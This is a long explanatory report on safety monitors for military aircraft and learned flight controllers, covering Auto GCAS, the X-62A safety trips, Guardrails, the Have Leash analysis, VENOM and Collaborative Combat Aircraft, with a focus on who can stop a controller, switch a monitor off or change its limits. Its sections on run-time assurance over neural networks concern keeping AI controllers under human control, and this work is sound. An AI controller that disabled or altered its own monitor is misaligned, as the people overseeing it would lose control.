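By 2022 the Air Force Safety Center had credited the system with saving 11 F-16s, and a colonel there said 15 people were alive because of it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The difference of three probably comes from the F-22, another fighter, whose own ground-collision system activated in three incidents between 2016 and 2021. Cremedas reports that the Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin regards only one as definite. To count a save, someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered unaided.

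Hobbs and Li, who worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported in 2023 that the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is the newest count from inside the Air Force, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the manufacturer giving the same numbers as minimums. In some cases there is little doubt that the system saved the pilot. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over the same Nevada range in January and July 2020. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

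Crashes of aircraft without Auto GCAS suggest that the system could have saved more lives. In 2001 an F-16 without it flew into the ground, killing Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. An officer at Edwards Air Force Base later said that an automatic recovery could have saved them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a pilot named LaCourse died in 2014, in the same month that Auto GCAS saved its first pilot by pulling him out of a steep strafing attack. The Air Force had only just begun installing the system.

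Nobody had switched the system off before either crash, so neither is evidence about the risk of letting pilots do so. The counts of saves don't measure that risk either. To estimate it, an analyst would need to know how many hours pilots fly with the system off and how many crashes happen in those hours, and the Air Force's public tallies include neither. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an Air Force programme to expand and upgrade the system.

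### The F/A-18's limited override

The F/A-18 Hornet, another American fighter, gives its pilot something between a selector and an off switch. Its flight-control computers limit the load to about 7.5 g at normal fighting weight to protect the airframe. Under the US Navy's flight manual for the A to D models, a pilot in an emergency can raise that limit by 33%, to about 10 g. To do this, the pilot pulls the stick almost fully back and briefly presses the paddle switch, a small lever on the front of the stick. A caution appears in the cockpit, and the computers store a maintenance code so that the ground crew know the limit was raised. The normal limit returns when the pilot moves the stick back towards neutral.

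This relaxes the outer limit, whereas the "min" setting on the F-16 only moves the trigger threshold. The designers could allow it because engineers conventionally build an airframe to withstand 1.5 times its limit load without breaking, which in this case is 11.25 g. At 10 g, the pilot has used two-thirds of the margin between the limit load and 11.25 g. That may have bent part of the airframe, but the wings should not break off, an assurance that an unlimited override would not offer.

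The Hornet's override also avoids the usual danger of restoring a limit while the aircraft is exceeding it, because the old limit comes back only when the stick is near neutral and the load is already falling. The pilot doesn't have to reset anything, whereas an F-16 pilot who has turned Auto GCAS off for one low pass has to remember to turn it back on.

This kind of override suits a limit that a pilot might need to exceed for a few seconds, for example to avoid hitting the ground. It would not help a pilot whose monitor is using false readings, because those can be off by far more than a third.

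### Two airliners that responded to false sensor data

Modern Airbus airliners have flight-envelope protection, a monitor built into the flight-control software. Among other things, it pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, measured by vanes on the fuselage, gets so high that the wing may stall. Pilots have no switch that turns off only this protection, and two incidents in which the measurements were wrong show what can happen as a result.

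Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of the three air data units on the Airbus A330 began producing false spikes in its data. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), when an angle-of-attack reading suddenly jumped, the flight-control computers discarded it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike came at the end of that interval, the computers accepted it as genuine. This happened on flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down hard, though the aircraft was not close to stalling. People and objects hit the ceiling. The aircraft dived again less than three minutes later. The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

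The autopilot was already off, so disconnecting it could not stop the dive. The captain pulled back on his sidestick as soon as the nose dropped, but the aircraft did not respond at first. Switching off flight-control computers or air data units could have removed the protection, but the crew faced many contradictory warnings and had no procedure that identified this fault. After the second dive, the system automatically reverted to alternate law, a simpler control mode without the full protection. The investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

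Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found that two of its three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen during the climb. Because the two stuck vanes gave matching readings, the computers rejected the third, which was working. The angle that triggers the protection decreases as an airliner approaches the speed of sound. As the aircraft accelerated, this threshold fell below the frozen reading, and the nose went down near 31,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

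This crew could partly counter the descent and, more importantly, had time to find a solution. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick back, but had to keep holding it there. The pilots consulted Lufthansa's technicians on the ground and eventually cut off air data to the flight-control computers. The aircraft reverted to alternate law, the nose-down push stopped, and they flew on to Munich. Nobody was hurt. That December, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency warned in an emergency directive that in the worst case even a fully pulled sidestick would not stop such a dive. It told crews to leave one air data unit on and turn off the other two. This procedure switches the protection off, but it is awkward because pilots have to disable healthy sensors and lose other functions too.

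A dedicated switch would almost certainly have helped on the Lufthansa flight, where the pilots had many minutes to find the cause and act on it. On the Qantas flight, it could not have prevented the first dive, which was over within seconds. It might have prevented the second, but only if the crew had worked out in under three minutes which of many functions was at fault. Pilots also won't look for a switch if they don't know the automatic function exists. Hobbs and Li raise a related point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where US investigators blamed poor training and information withheld from flight crews.

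Both Airbus crews most obviously lacked the power to interrupt the automation, which F-16 pilots have in addition to the off switch. The Qantas captain's stick had no effect at first, and the Lufthansa captain could resist the push only by holding the stick back. An F-16 pilot can stop a false recovery without having to diagnose it or switch the system off. The off switch is useful beyond this only when false recoveries keep coming, or when the pilot wants to fly in a way that even the "min" setting would interrupt.

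### The case against the switch

Auto GCAS saves pilots who are in no condition to make decisions. A pilot who has blacked out can't switch the system back on, and one who is disoriented may not see any reason to. The decision to turn it off therefore comes earlier, from a pilot who is alert and confident and can't know that he will pass out twenty minutes later. If he turns it off because a false recovery irritated him, he loses its protection for the rest of the flight, and perhaps for later flights if turning it off becomes a habit.

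The Airbus remedy has the same weakness. Alternate law rescued the Lufthansa flight by removing the stall protection, but in 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 lost that protection when they needed it. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of their A330 over the Atlantic, the aircraft reverted to alternate law, and the pilots, who did not understand what was happening, pulled the nose up until the wing stalled. All 228 people on board died. The accident shows that trained pilots can badly misjudge an aircraft when a protection has gone, although this crew had not chosen to disengage anything.

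The F-16 is probably still better off with the switch. The designers could not foresee every kind of flying, and the system would have saved nobody if pilots had refused to accept it. But the pilot can already interrupt the system, which gives him much of the switch's protection against false alarms. The switch's drawbacks could also be reduced. The system could turn itself back on after a set time or at a safe height, as the Hornet's limit restores itself, and the pilot would still have full authority for the few minutes he needs it. The system could also record each use of the switch for the squadron to review.

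Turning off a monitor can be riskier when the primary controller is a neural network, because the network may have learned to rely on the monitor. When a pilot turns off Auto GCAS, a trained human is still flying the jet and will see and avoid the ground on nearly every flight. The argument from trust is also weaker when the monitor interrupts a network rather than a pilot, who might resent it. If the monitor malfunctions, a pilot on board can disengage the network instead of turning off the monitor, and fly the aircraft himself.

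## The X-62A and VENOM test aircraft: learned controllers with a pilot aboard

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on two kinds of modified F-16, each time with a pilot aboard who could take over. The X-62A VISTA is a single research aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the VENOM aircraft are six fighters at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Public accounts explain fairly well who can stop the learned controller in flight, but contain much less information about who can change its limits.

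### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades to test new flight-control designs. Because any new design can go wrong, the aircraft had a monitor long before it carried a neural network. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, this monitor is a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. The school left the safety trips unchanged when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022.

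When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting", because things still seem to be going badly at first and improve only slowly. But he said the trips protect the aircraft very well. The school has rated all its AI test flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

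The handover works because the trips confine experiments to a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can safely fly in, which leaves the safety pilot some margin. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists variables the trips may monitor, such as angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll rate, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. A trip can stop a network from pulling too many g, but none of these variables gives the aircraft's position, so a second monitor or the pilot has to keep the aircraft inside the test range and away from other traffic.

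This is a Simplex architecture with a human as the backup controller. It is also latched, because a trip ends the test and the network does not regain control when the aircraft returns within its limits.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights of 2022 and 2023

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test whether learned agents could dogfight. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese news report, lists 12 flights in December 2022, in which the agents flew simulated combat at close and longer range while staying inside set airspace boundaries. In September 2023, an agent fought an F-16 flown by a human. Soha links 21 test flights to the dogfights, but it is unclear whether these include the first 12.

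Shield AI was one of the companies that built the agents. *Autonomy for the World*, by one of its engineers, reports that the company trained them with reinforcement learning in simulators that ran millions of dogfights a day, matching the best agents against increasingly capable opponents. Before a live flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of the fights it started in an attacking position, lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive, and show that it worked on the aircraft's real hardware. In the air, the "knock-it-off" criteria for ending a practice fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Shield AI does not specify whether software or the pilots enforced them.

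The safety pilots could switch the agent off and take the controls at any time. When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, it said the pilots had not needed to do so. That statement covers only the pilots' switch, so some of the automatic safety trips may still have activated.

A switch in the cockpit could not have covered every danger in these fights. Soha reports that the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres an hour. If they had been flying straight at each other, they would have collided in about 1.1 seconds. It is hard for a safety pilot to notice the problem, decide to act and move the aircraft out of the way in that time. Pilots can stop the agent earlier to compensate, but then they also end some fights that would have gone well.

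When the pilots wanted the agent to behave differently, engineers changed it on the ground. On early flights, the agent closed too aggressively on its target before firing. The pilots suggested limiting its closing speed based on distance, and the engineers added that constraint to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The engineers made such changes between consecutive flights, which is fast for flight software. During a fight, a pilot who disliked what the agent was doing could only stop it.

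### The X-62A in 2026

The X-62A is still flying learned agents. In April 2026 an agent used infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* both report that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Test Pilot School plans to add a radar, more computing power and new data links.

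A second test campaign that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within "user-established operational limits", according to the school's release on EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. "User-established" suggests that someone other than the monitor's designer chooses at least some of the limits. The release does not identify these users or specify whether they can change a limit after take-off.

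### Guardrails: a monitor that shares control

Guardrails, the blending monitor built by Singletary and colleagues, flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points in five flights. The researchers, who published the results in 2026, believe Guardrails was the first controller based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

The X-62A can fly entirely under an AI agent, but a human pilot was the primary controller in these tests. The researchers told the pilot to push against the limits, which made the tests demanding for the monitor. The tests are weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a pilot can understand why the stick has stopped working normally and adjust, while a network may respond unpredictably if its training never included such interference.

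Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of the backup controller:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is the backup controller's share. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup controller does. The monitor calculates it from h_safe, the smallest margin to any limit that it predicts for the backup manoeuvre:

λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_safe))

The engineers choose β, a positive number that sets how close to the limit the monitor starts to have a noticeable effect. Suppose the pilot commands 4 g to climb through a ceiling, while the backup controller commands 1 g.

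| β × h_safe | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.0 g |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3.6 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.9 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.2 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 g |

For the load limits, the monitor clipped commands to between 0.2 g and 4 g instead of blending them. Because this limited the command and not the load itself, the measured load slightly exceeded 4 g. The researchers accepted these overshoots to keep the design simpler.

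### How much authority the pilot kept

The altitude tests used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then to dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between the two. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some influence on the aircraft. When the pilot pushed the nose down to leave the ceiling, λ fell quickly to zero, because the designers wanted the monitor to resist only movement towards a limit.

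While the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it approached the limit, λ rose and the backup controller pushed it away. As the margin grew, λ fell, the pilot's command counted for more and the aircraft moved back towards the limit. The researchers could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup controller a larger share near the limit or by making its manoeuvre more forceful. They did neither because leaving the pilot adequate authority there was a high priority.

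They also noticed that the monitor began to act farther from the floor than it needed to. Adjusting β alone cannot fix both problems, since a smaller value gives the backup controller more control near the limit but also makes it intervene earlier. A value that suits a pilot may not suit a neural network, because a pilot benefits from feeling that the stick still works near the limit, while engineers have no such reason to preserve a network's influence there.

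The pilot had much less influence in the geofence test. After the monitor turned the aircraft parallel to the fence, the pilot commanded a hard roll towards it for about 25 seconds. λ was close to 1 throughout, and the monitor cancelled almost all of the input.

In a later test that combined the fence, the floor and the load limits, the monitor banked the jet to 75 degrees while the pilot tried to bank the other way. It returned control when the pilot turned away from the fence, and took it back when the pilot flew at the fence again with the nose down. As the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled hard to climb, and the monitor allowed the climb but limited the load to 4 g. In another test, the pilot tried to break the limits several times over ten minutes, and the monitor kept the jet from crossing the fence or the floor each time.

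The capped climb shows how one rule can restrict a pilot who is trying to obey another. The floor was an imaginary line high above the desert, so the 4 g limit created no danger of hitting the ground. Near real terrain, a pilot might need more than 4 g to avoid a crash, and the F/A-18's temporary override exists for this kind of emergency.

The pilot could not override Guardrails with the stick but could still disengage it. One test ended about 140 seconds into the recording, when a pilot took over and disengaged the monitor. Singletary and colleagues do not describe the control the pilot used or say which of the two seats it was in. As with Auto GCAS, the person whose commands the monitor restricts can also turn it off. This is reasonable for a trained pilot, but a learned controller should not be able to turn off the monitor.

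Different test points used different combinations of limits, so someone must have selected a new rule set between some of them. The five flights covered 14 test points, so at least one flight included three or more. The researchers do not report whether anyone changed a limit during a flight, and they may have avoided the need by grouping tests with the same limits into one flight.

### Who could command the monitor on a neural-network wingman

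Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues' 2022 paper analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. The test would put a monitor over a neural network, which the Guardrails flights did not do. The researchers, most of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, wrote the analysis before building the system. In the plan, the network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman is the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer aboard. The monitor selects the safe command closest to the network's output, rather than mixing in a backup command.

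The wingman has three layers of protection. The monitor keeps it inside a geofence and away from the lead aircraft. The safety trips, which the paper calls the envelope protection monitor, track how the aircraft is flying. The safety pilot watches everything, including hazards that neither program covers, such as the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft. The analysts require the monitor to keep its manoeuvres within the limits of the safety trips, because a manoeuvre outside them could set off a trip and end the test.

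The analysts drew up a list of every signal between these parts, which shows who has authority over what.

| Sender | What they can send |
|---|---|
| Safety pilot or test engineer | On, off, "risk level" and other settings for the monitor, and settings for the neural network |
| Safety pilot | An order to the safety trips to hand over control |
| Neural network | Flight commands for the monitor to check |
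| Pilot of the lead aircraft | Position reports and spoken instructions |
| Ground station | Confirmations and spoken instructions |

Only the two people aboard the wingman can change the monitor's settings. The ground team chooses the test points, and both the ground team and the lead pilot can end the test, but neither has a direct connection to the monitor. They would have to ask someone aboard to change a limit. The network cannot alter the rules that restrict it, because it sends the monitor only its next flight command. The paper does not define "risk level", so it is unclear how far that setting would relax the monitor.

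The plan expressly allows for changes in flight. Hobbs and colleagues expected the pilot or engineer to need to enter a new geofence during the test as conditions on the range changed. They attached three conditions:

- The safety pilot must be flying when the change takes effect.
- The software must check that the aircraft is far enough from the new fence to stay inside it, and far enough from the lead aircraft.
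- If the new fence is not feasible, the pilot must learn this immediately.

This check is much like the acceptance test that a monitor could run before adopting a new limit. The team debated whether the monitor or the cockpit interface should run the check, and chose the interface so that a bad value never reaches the monitor. But the aircraft keeps moving after the check, so a fence that was feasible when the engineer entered it may not be when the network takes over. The safety pilot flies during the change, which reduces this risk because he can hold a safe position until the flight test restarts.

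The analysts also considered typing errors. They require the units to be obvious to the operator and the software to reject unreasonable values. An operator who enters a separation of 500, meaning metres, when the software expects feet would set a limit less than a third as large as intended.

### Engagements and disengagements that the analysis judged unsafe

The researchers used systems-theoretic process analysis. For each command, they asked whether it could be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, to fail to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to keep sending it too long or stop too soon.

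The pilot or engineer can turn the monitor off, but turning it back on can be dangerous. If the aircraft has crossed the geofence or come too close to the lead aircraft in the meantime, the monitor may have no safe command to give. The cockpit interface must therefore check for a violation and alert the crew before they turn the monitor back on. It is only required to warn them, so they could presumably go ahead anyway. Auto GCAS avoids part of this problem by staying passive when its recovery cannot work.

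A fault could also create danger by leaving the network in control when the safety pilot asks for the aircraft or the aircraft exceeds one of the safety trips' limits. The analysis therefore requires the system to default to the safety pilot when the safety trips develop a fault or the monitor sends no signal. This is a good rule when an alert pilot is aboard, but otherwise the default would leave nobody in control.

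A handover can go wrong even if the switch works. If the display shows that the network is flying after the safety trips have passed control to the pilot, the pilot might not realise it, and no one would be flying. If the display instead shows that the pilot has control while the network is still flying, the pilot could take over needlessly and ruin the test. Pilots who don't know the limits well may also take over too early, so the analysts want every pre-flight briefing to include them. A pilot who is distracted or has lost sight of the lead aircraft may take over too late, and should end the test before there is an emergency.

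The plan requires the aircraft to record the monitor's inputs and outputs and whether the monitor is active. Investigators could then see when someone had turned the monitor off, which the published Auto GCAS requirements do not ensure. But the plan does not require a record of which of the two people aboard made a change or why.

These are requirements for a proposed test, and the researchers describe them as work in progress. They show what the researchers thought a crew should be able to do, but they are not evidence that any crew has done it.

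### The VENOM F-16s

VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, moves learned agents from a unique research aircraft to ordinary fighters. According to DARPA (2026), a team from the agency and the Air Force automated the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing the jet's core software. Several participants in the Air Combat Evolution programme designed the kit that connects an AI agent to the controls. The pilot moves between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". The modification includes an automatic throttle, so the agent can control the engine as well as the control surfaces.

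Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded a test squadron at Eglin when the first aircraft arrived in 2024, said that VENOM pilots would be able to "start and stop specific algorithms" in real time. The statement appears in Lockheed Martin's *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing*, a reprint of an Air Force release, and in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), which also quotes him as saying that the aircraft would never fly without a human component. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, on the Air Force's website, confirms that the test pilot can "start and stop the autonomy in real time".

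Gagnon's phrase "specific algorithms" suggests that a pilot might stop one function, such as an attack tactic, and leave others running, while King's wording and DARPA's switch suggest a simpler choice between the agent and the pilot. A selective switch would give the pilot finer control, but engineers would have to test more combinations of running and stopped functions, including those in which a running function depends on a stopped one.

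VENOM also has limits that the agent cannot override. Before the first flight, engineers planned to use an F-16 simulator to confirm that the agent could not exceed its limits "regardless of the commands given to it" or make a manoeuvre that would damage the aircraft or injure the pilot. King does not describe the mechanism that enforces these limits or mention a cockpit control for changing them. The Air Force has not published an account of VENOM's protections as detailed as those of the X-62A's safety trips.

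King (2026) reports in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* that the first VENOM flights, in June 2026, checked that the modified aircraft worked safely, and that an agent controlled one in July. Svan (2026) adds in Stars and Stripes that a human pilot handled the take-off and was ready to take over at any time. According to Aerospace America, the agents will start with dogfights and then fight single opponents at increasing distances, eventually too far away for a pilot to see. They will then move on to fights between pairs of aircraft. The flights are part of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which is meant to prepare for human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

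### Stopping an algorithm and editing a limit

When a VENOM pilot stops an algorithm, the learned controller loses some or all of its control, but its limits don't change. Editing a limit keeps the controller flying, but under different rules. The difference matters if, for example, another aircraft enters the test range and the geofence has to move. The pilot can stop the controller and steer clear, but if he restarts it with the old geofence, it may fly straight back towards the other aircraft. He has to fly the rest of the mission himself unless someone can change the geofence.

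| Aircraft or plan | Can a pilot stop the learned controller? | Can the crew switch the monitor off? | Can the crew edit a limit in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A safety trips | Yes | No such control reported | No such control reported |
| Guardrails tests | A human was flying | Yes, and a pilot did | None reported |
| Have Leash plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the safety pilot flies |
| VENOM | Yes | No such control reported | No such control reported |

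No account of an actual flight describes anyone changing a limit in the air. Only the plan for Have Leash, a hypothetical test, provides for it. Engineers may have done it on the X-62A without publishing it, since the school's reference to limits set by users could refer to changes made before or after take-off.

A test team has good reasons to keep the limits fixed during a flight. The team plans each manoeuvre in advance, control room staff monitor the flight, and ending it early does little harm. A combat mission is less predictable, and stopping the agent could mean abandoning the task. The Have Leash procedure would still work there if a pilot were aboard to fly the aircraft while someone changed the rules. On an uncrewed aircraft, the network or an automatic holding manoeuvre would have to control the aircraft during the change.

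## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: authority at a ground station or in another cockpit

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, so anyone correcting one in flight has to use a radio link. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous because a person gives the aircraft a task and software works out how to do it. The Air Force aims to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Pentagon has requested $996.5 million to buy them in fiscal year 2027, according to budget documents cited in Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

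General Atomics and Anduril build the first models, and both won production contracts in June 2026. General Atomics has flown its YFQ-42A since August 2025. Taylor (2025) reported in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* that Anduril began testing its YFQ-44A later that year. On those first flights, the YFQ-44A followed a mission plan while an operator stayed "on the loop", which usually means that a person watches and can step in but does not steer.

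### How A-GRA divides the software

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard that divides the aircraft's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. According to the U.S. Air Force's slide presentation *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions. A separate company can supply the mission autonomy, which handles tactics. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use the aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

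An order passes through both programs. If a fighter pilot tells the uncrewed aircraft to patrol an area, the mission software chooses the route and turns and sends them through a standard interface to the flight software, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable.

The U.S. Air Force wants to change the mission software often without having the whole aircraft approved again. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, a July 2026 release, promises rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness". This can only work if the flight software keeps the aircraft within its approved limits whatever the mission software requests. The arrangement then resembles a Simplex architecture, with the mission software as the unverified primary controller. This resemblance is an inference, because neither the slides nor the Air Force's *Air Force validates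 open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* mentions a runtime-assurance monitor or a backup manoeuvre.

Brat and Pai's recommendations for NASA also would not support the promise in so strong a form, because they do not relax any of the primary controller's assurance obligations. An aircraft running a new mission program might obey every flight limit and still fly too close to the fighter it accompanies, if no limit covers that distance.

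Who can change a limit depends on whether the flight software or the mission software enforces it. A load limit that protects the wings almost certainly belongs to the flight software, but the boundary of a patrol area could belong to either. If the mission software enforces the boundary, an operator can probably move it with an ordinary command, but a faulty mission program could ignore it. If the flight software enforces it, no mission program can take the aircraft across it, but someone needs a separate way to move it. The slides do not assign individual limits to either one.

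The crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 showed how slowly flight software can change. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. This was apparently a fault in the flight software, so better mission software would not have prevented it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that flights resumed after six weeks, once the company had updated the software. Six weeks is reasonable for a safety review, but at that pace nobody can correct a bad flight limit during a mission unless the designers have provided a control for it.

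### The YFQ-42A under a ground operator

In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with mission autonomy for the first time, using Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the test team enabled the autonomy from a ground console. One operator on the ground then sent the aircraft "various commands", which it carried out for more than four hours. Taylor calls them "mission-level commands" in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, but neither account lists them.

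The flight shows that a ground operator can direct the aircraft for four hours without steering it, but it reveals little about the operator's authority over the software's limits. An operator who can enable the autonomy can presumably disable it too, but General Atomics does not describe how, or what would fly the aircraft afterwards. The company also does not report how often the operator had to correct the software.

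Airforce Technology's *Collins and GA-ASI advance CCA with Sidekick flight demonstration* reports that the demonstration paired crewed and uncrewed aircraft. General Atomics mentions no crewed aircraft, and both accounts put the operator on the ground, so the flight is not evidence of control from a fighter.

### Replacing the mission software in flight

On 24 February 2026 the YFQ-44A flew under two mission programs without landing in between. Anduril says the aircraft flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then repeated the tests. The Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, so the flight mainly demonstrated that A-GRA works.

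General Atomics had already switched between two autonomy programs in 2025 on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for a CCA in tests. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the Air Force's website for the standard, lists a similar switch on a Northrop Grumman aircraft, which flew patrol and engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind and then returned to Northrop's program.

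Engineers cannot retrain a neural network during a mission, but an operator could swap a badly behaved program for another, provided engineers had tested the replacement and it was on board before take-off. The crewed test aircraft did not demonstrate this way of correcting a learned controller. The replacement may also have the same fault, for example if both programs misread the same sensor. It is unclear from the accounts of the February flight how much of Hivemind or Lattice is learned.

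The designated point may have been a useful precaution. A new program, like a new limit, needs a starting state from which the aircraft can fly safely, and a test team can choose one in advance. During a fight, the aircraft might be in a steep turn when someone orders the swap. The plan for Have Leash had the safety pilot fly while someone changed the rules. On a CCA, the flight software could hold the aircraft in a level circle until the new program is ready. Anduril does not describe what flew the aircraft between the two programs, or who ordered the change and from where.

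### Control from a fighter

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on the uncrewed aircraft turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. The Air Force compares the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology.

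Earlier tests with stand-in aircraft suggest what such directives might be. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* describes a demonstration in which an F-22 could order an MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. In a related US Navy test in December 2025, a simulated F/A-18 directed two real target drones to defend patrol areas against simulated enemies. Southern Maryland News Net reports that the drones flew under Hivemind, beyond the sight of their remote-control operator. A new waypoint may keep an aircraft out of danger, but none of these orders changes a limit in its flight software.

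The same order may also have a different effect after a software update. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that the Air Force will study how changes in mission autonomy affect both the aircraft and the "quarterback" who directs it. A pilot who has learned how closely one version follows an enemy may misjudge the next. Keeping the limits in the flight software would reduce this problem, because a mission autonomy update would not change the worst the aircraft could do.

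### "Pilot-defined parameters" in the live-fire test

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, says in the same announcement that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

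White's phrase is the clearest statement in these accounts that a pilot sets limits for a CCA's software, but it could mean at least two things. The pilot might approve a particular shot and leave the software to carry out the remaining steps. Or the pilot might set a target area and a time window, and the software would choose when to fire within them. The first reading fits the Air Force's promise about human decisions more easily. Under the second, a pilot who widened the area would relax a rule on the use of weapons, and the software might act on the change before anyone noticed a mistake.

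The Air Force does not specify what the parameters are or whether the pilot can change them after take-off. They probably concern the weapon and the target rather than load, speed or altitude, so authority over them does not imply authority over the limits that keep the aircraft in the air.

### What each role can change

The table covers only the accounts and Air Force releases discussed here.

| Role | What it can change in flight | What remains undisclosed |
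|---|---|---|
| Ground operator | Tasks. Someone at a ground console can also enable the autonomy. | The full list of commands, and whether any of them relaxes a limit or disengages a monitor |
| Fighter pilot | Tasks, and waypoints on the MQ-20 stand-in | Whether the pilot can change a flight limit or overrule the ground operator |
| Mission planner | Nothing reported. The planner's work precedes take-off. | Whether a plan contains limits, and who may send a new one in flight |
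| Software supplier | Nothing reported, although the aircraft can switch between suppliers' programs | Whether company staff or the Air Force controlled the switch |
| Airworthiness authority | Nothing reported | Which limits it approved, and whether anyone may exceed them in an emergency |

The mission planner may have more influence than the table suggests, because an aircraft that follows a plan depends on the routes and boundaries someone entered. The Air Force has a separate standard for ground systems, including mission planning, but Open Arsenal's *Terrestrial Government Reference Architecture (T-GRA)* lists that standard as not yet available.

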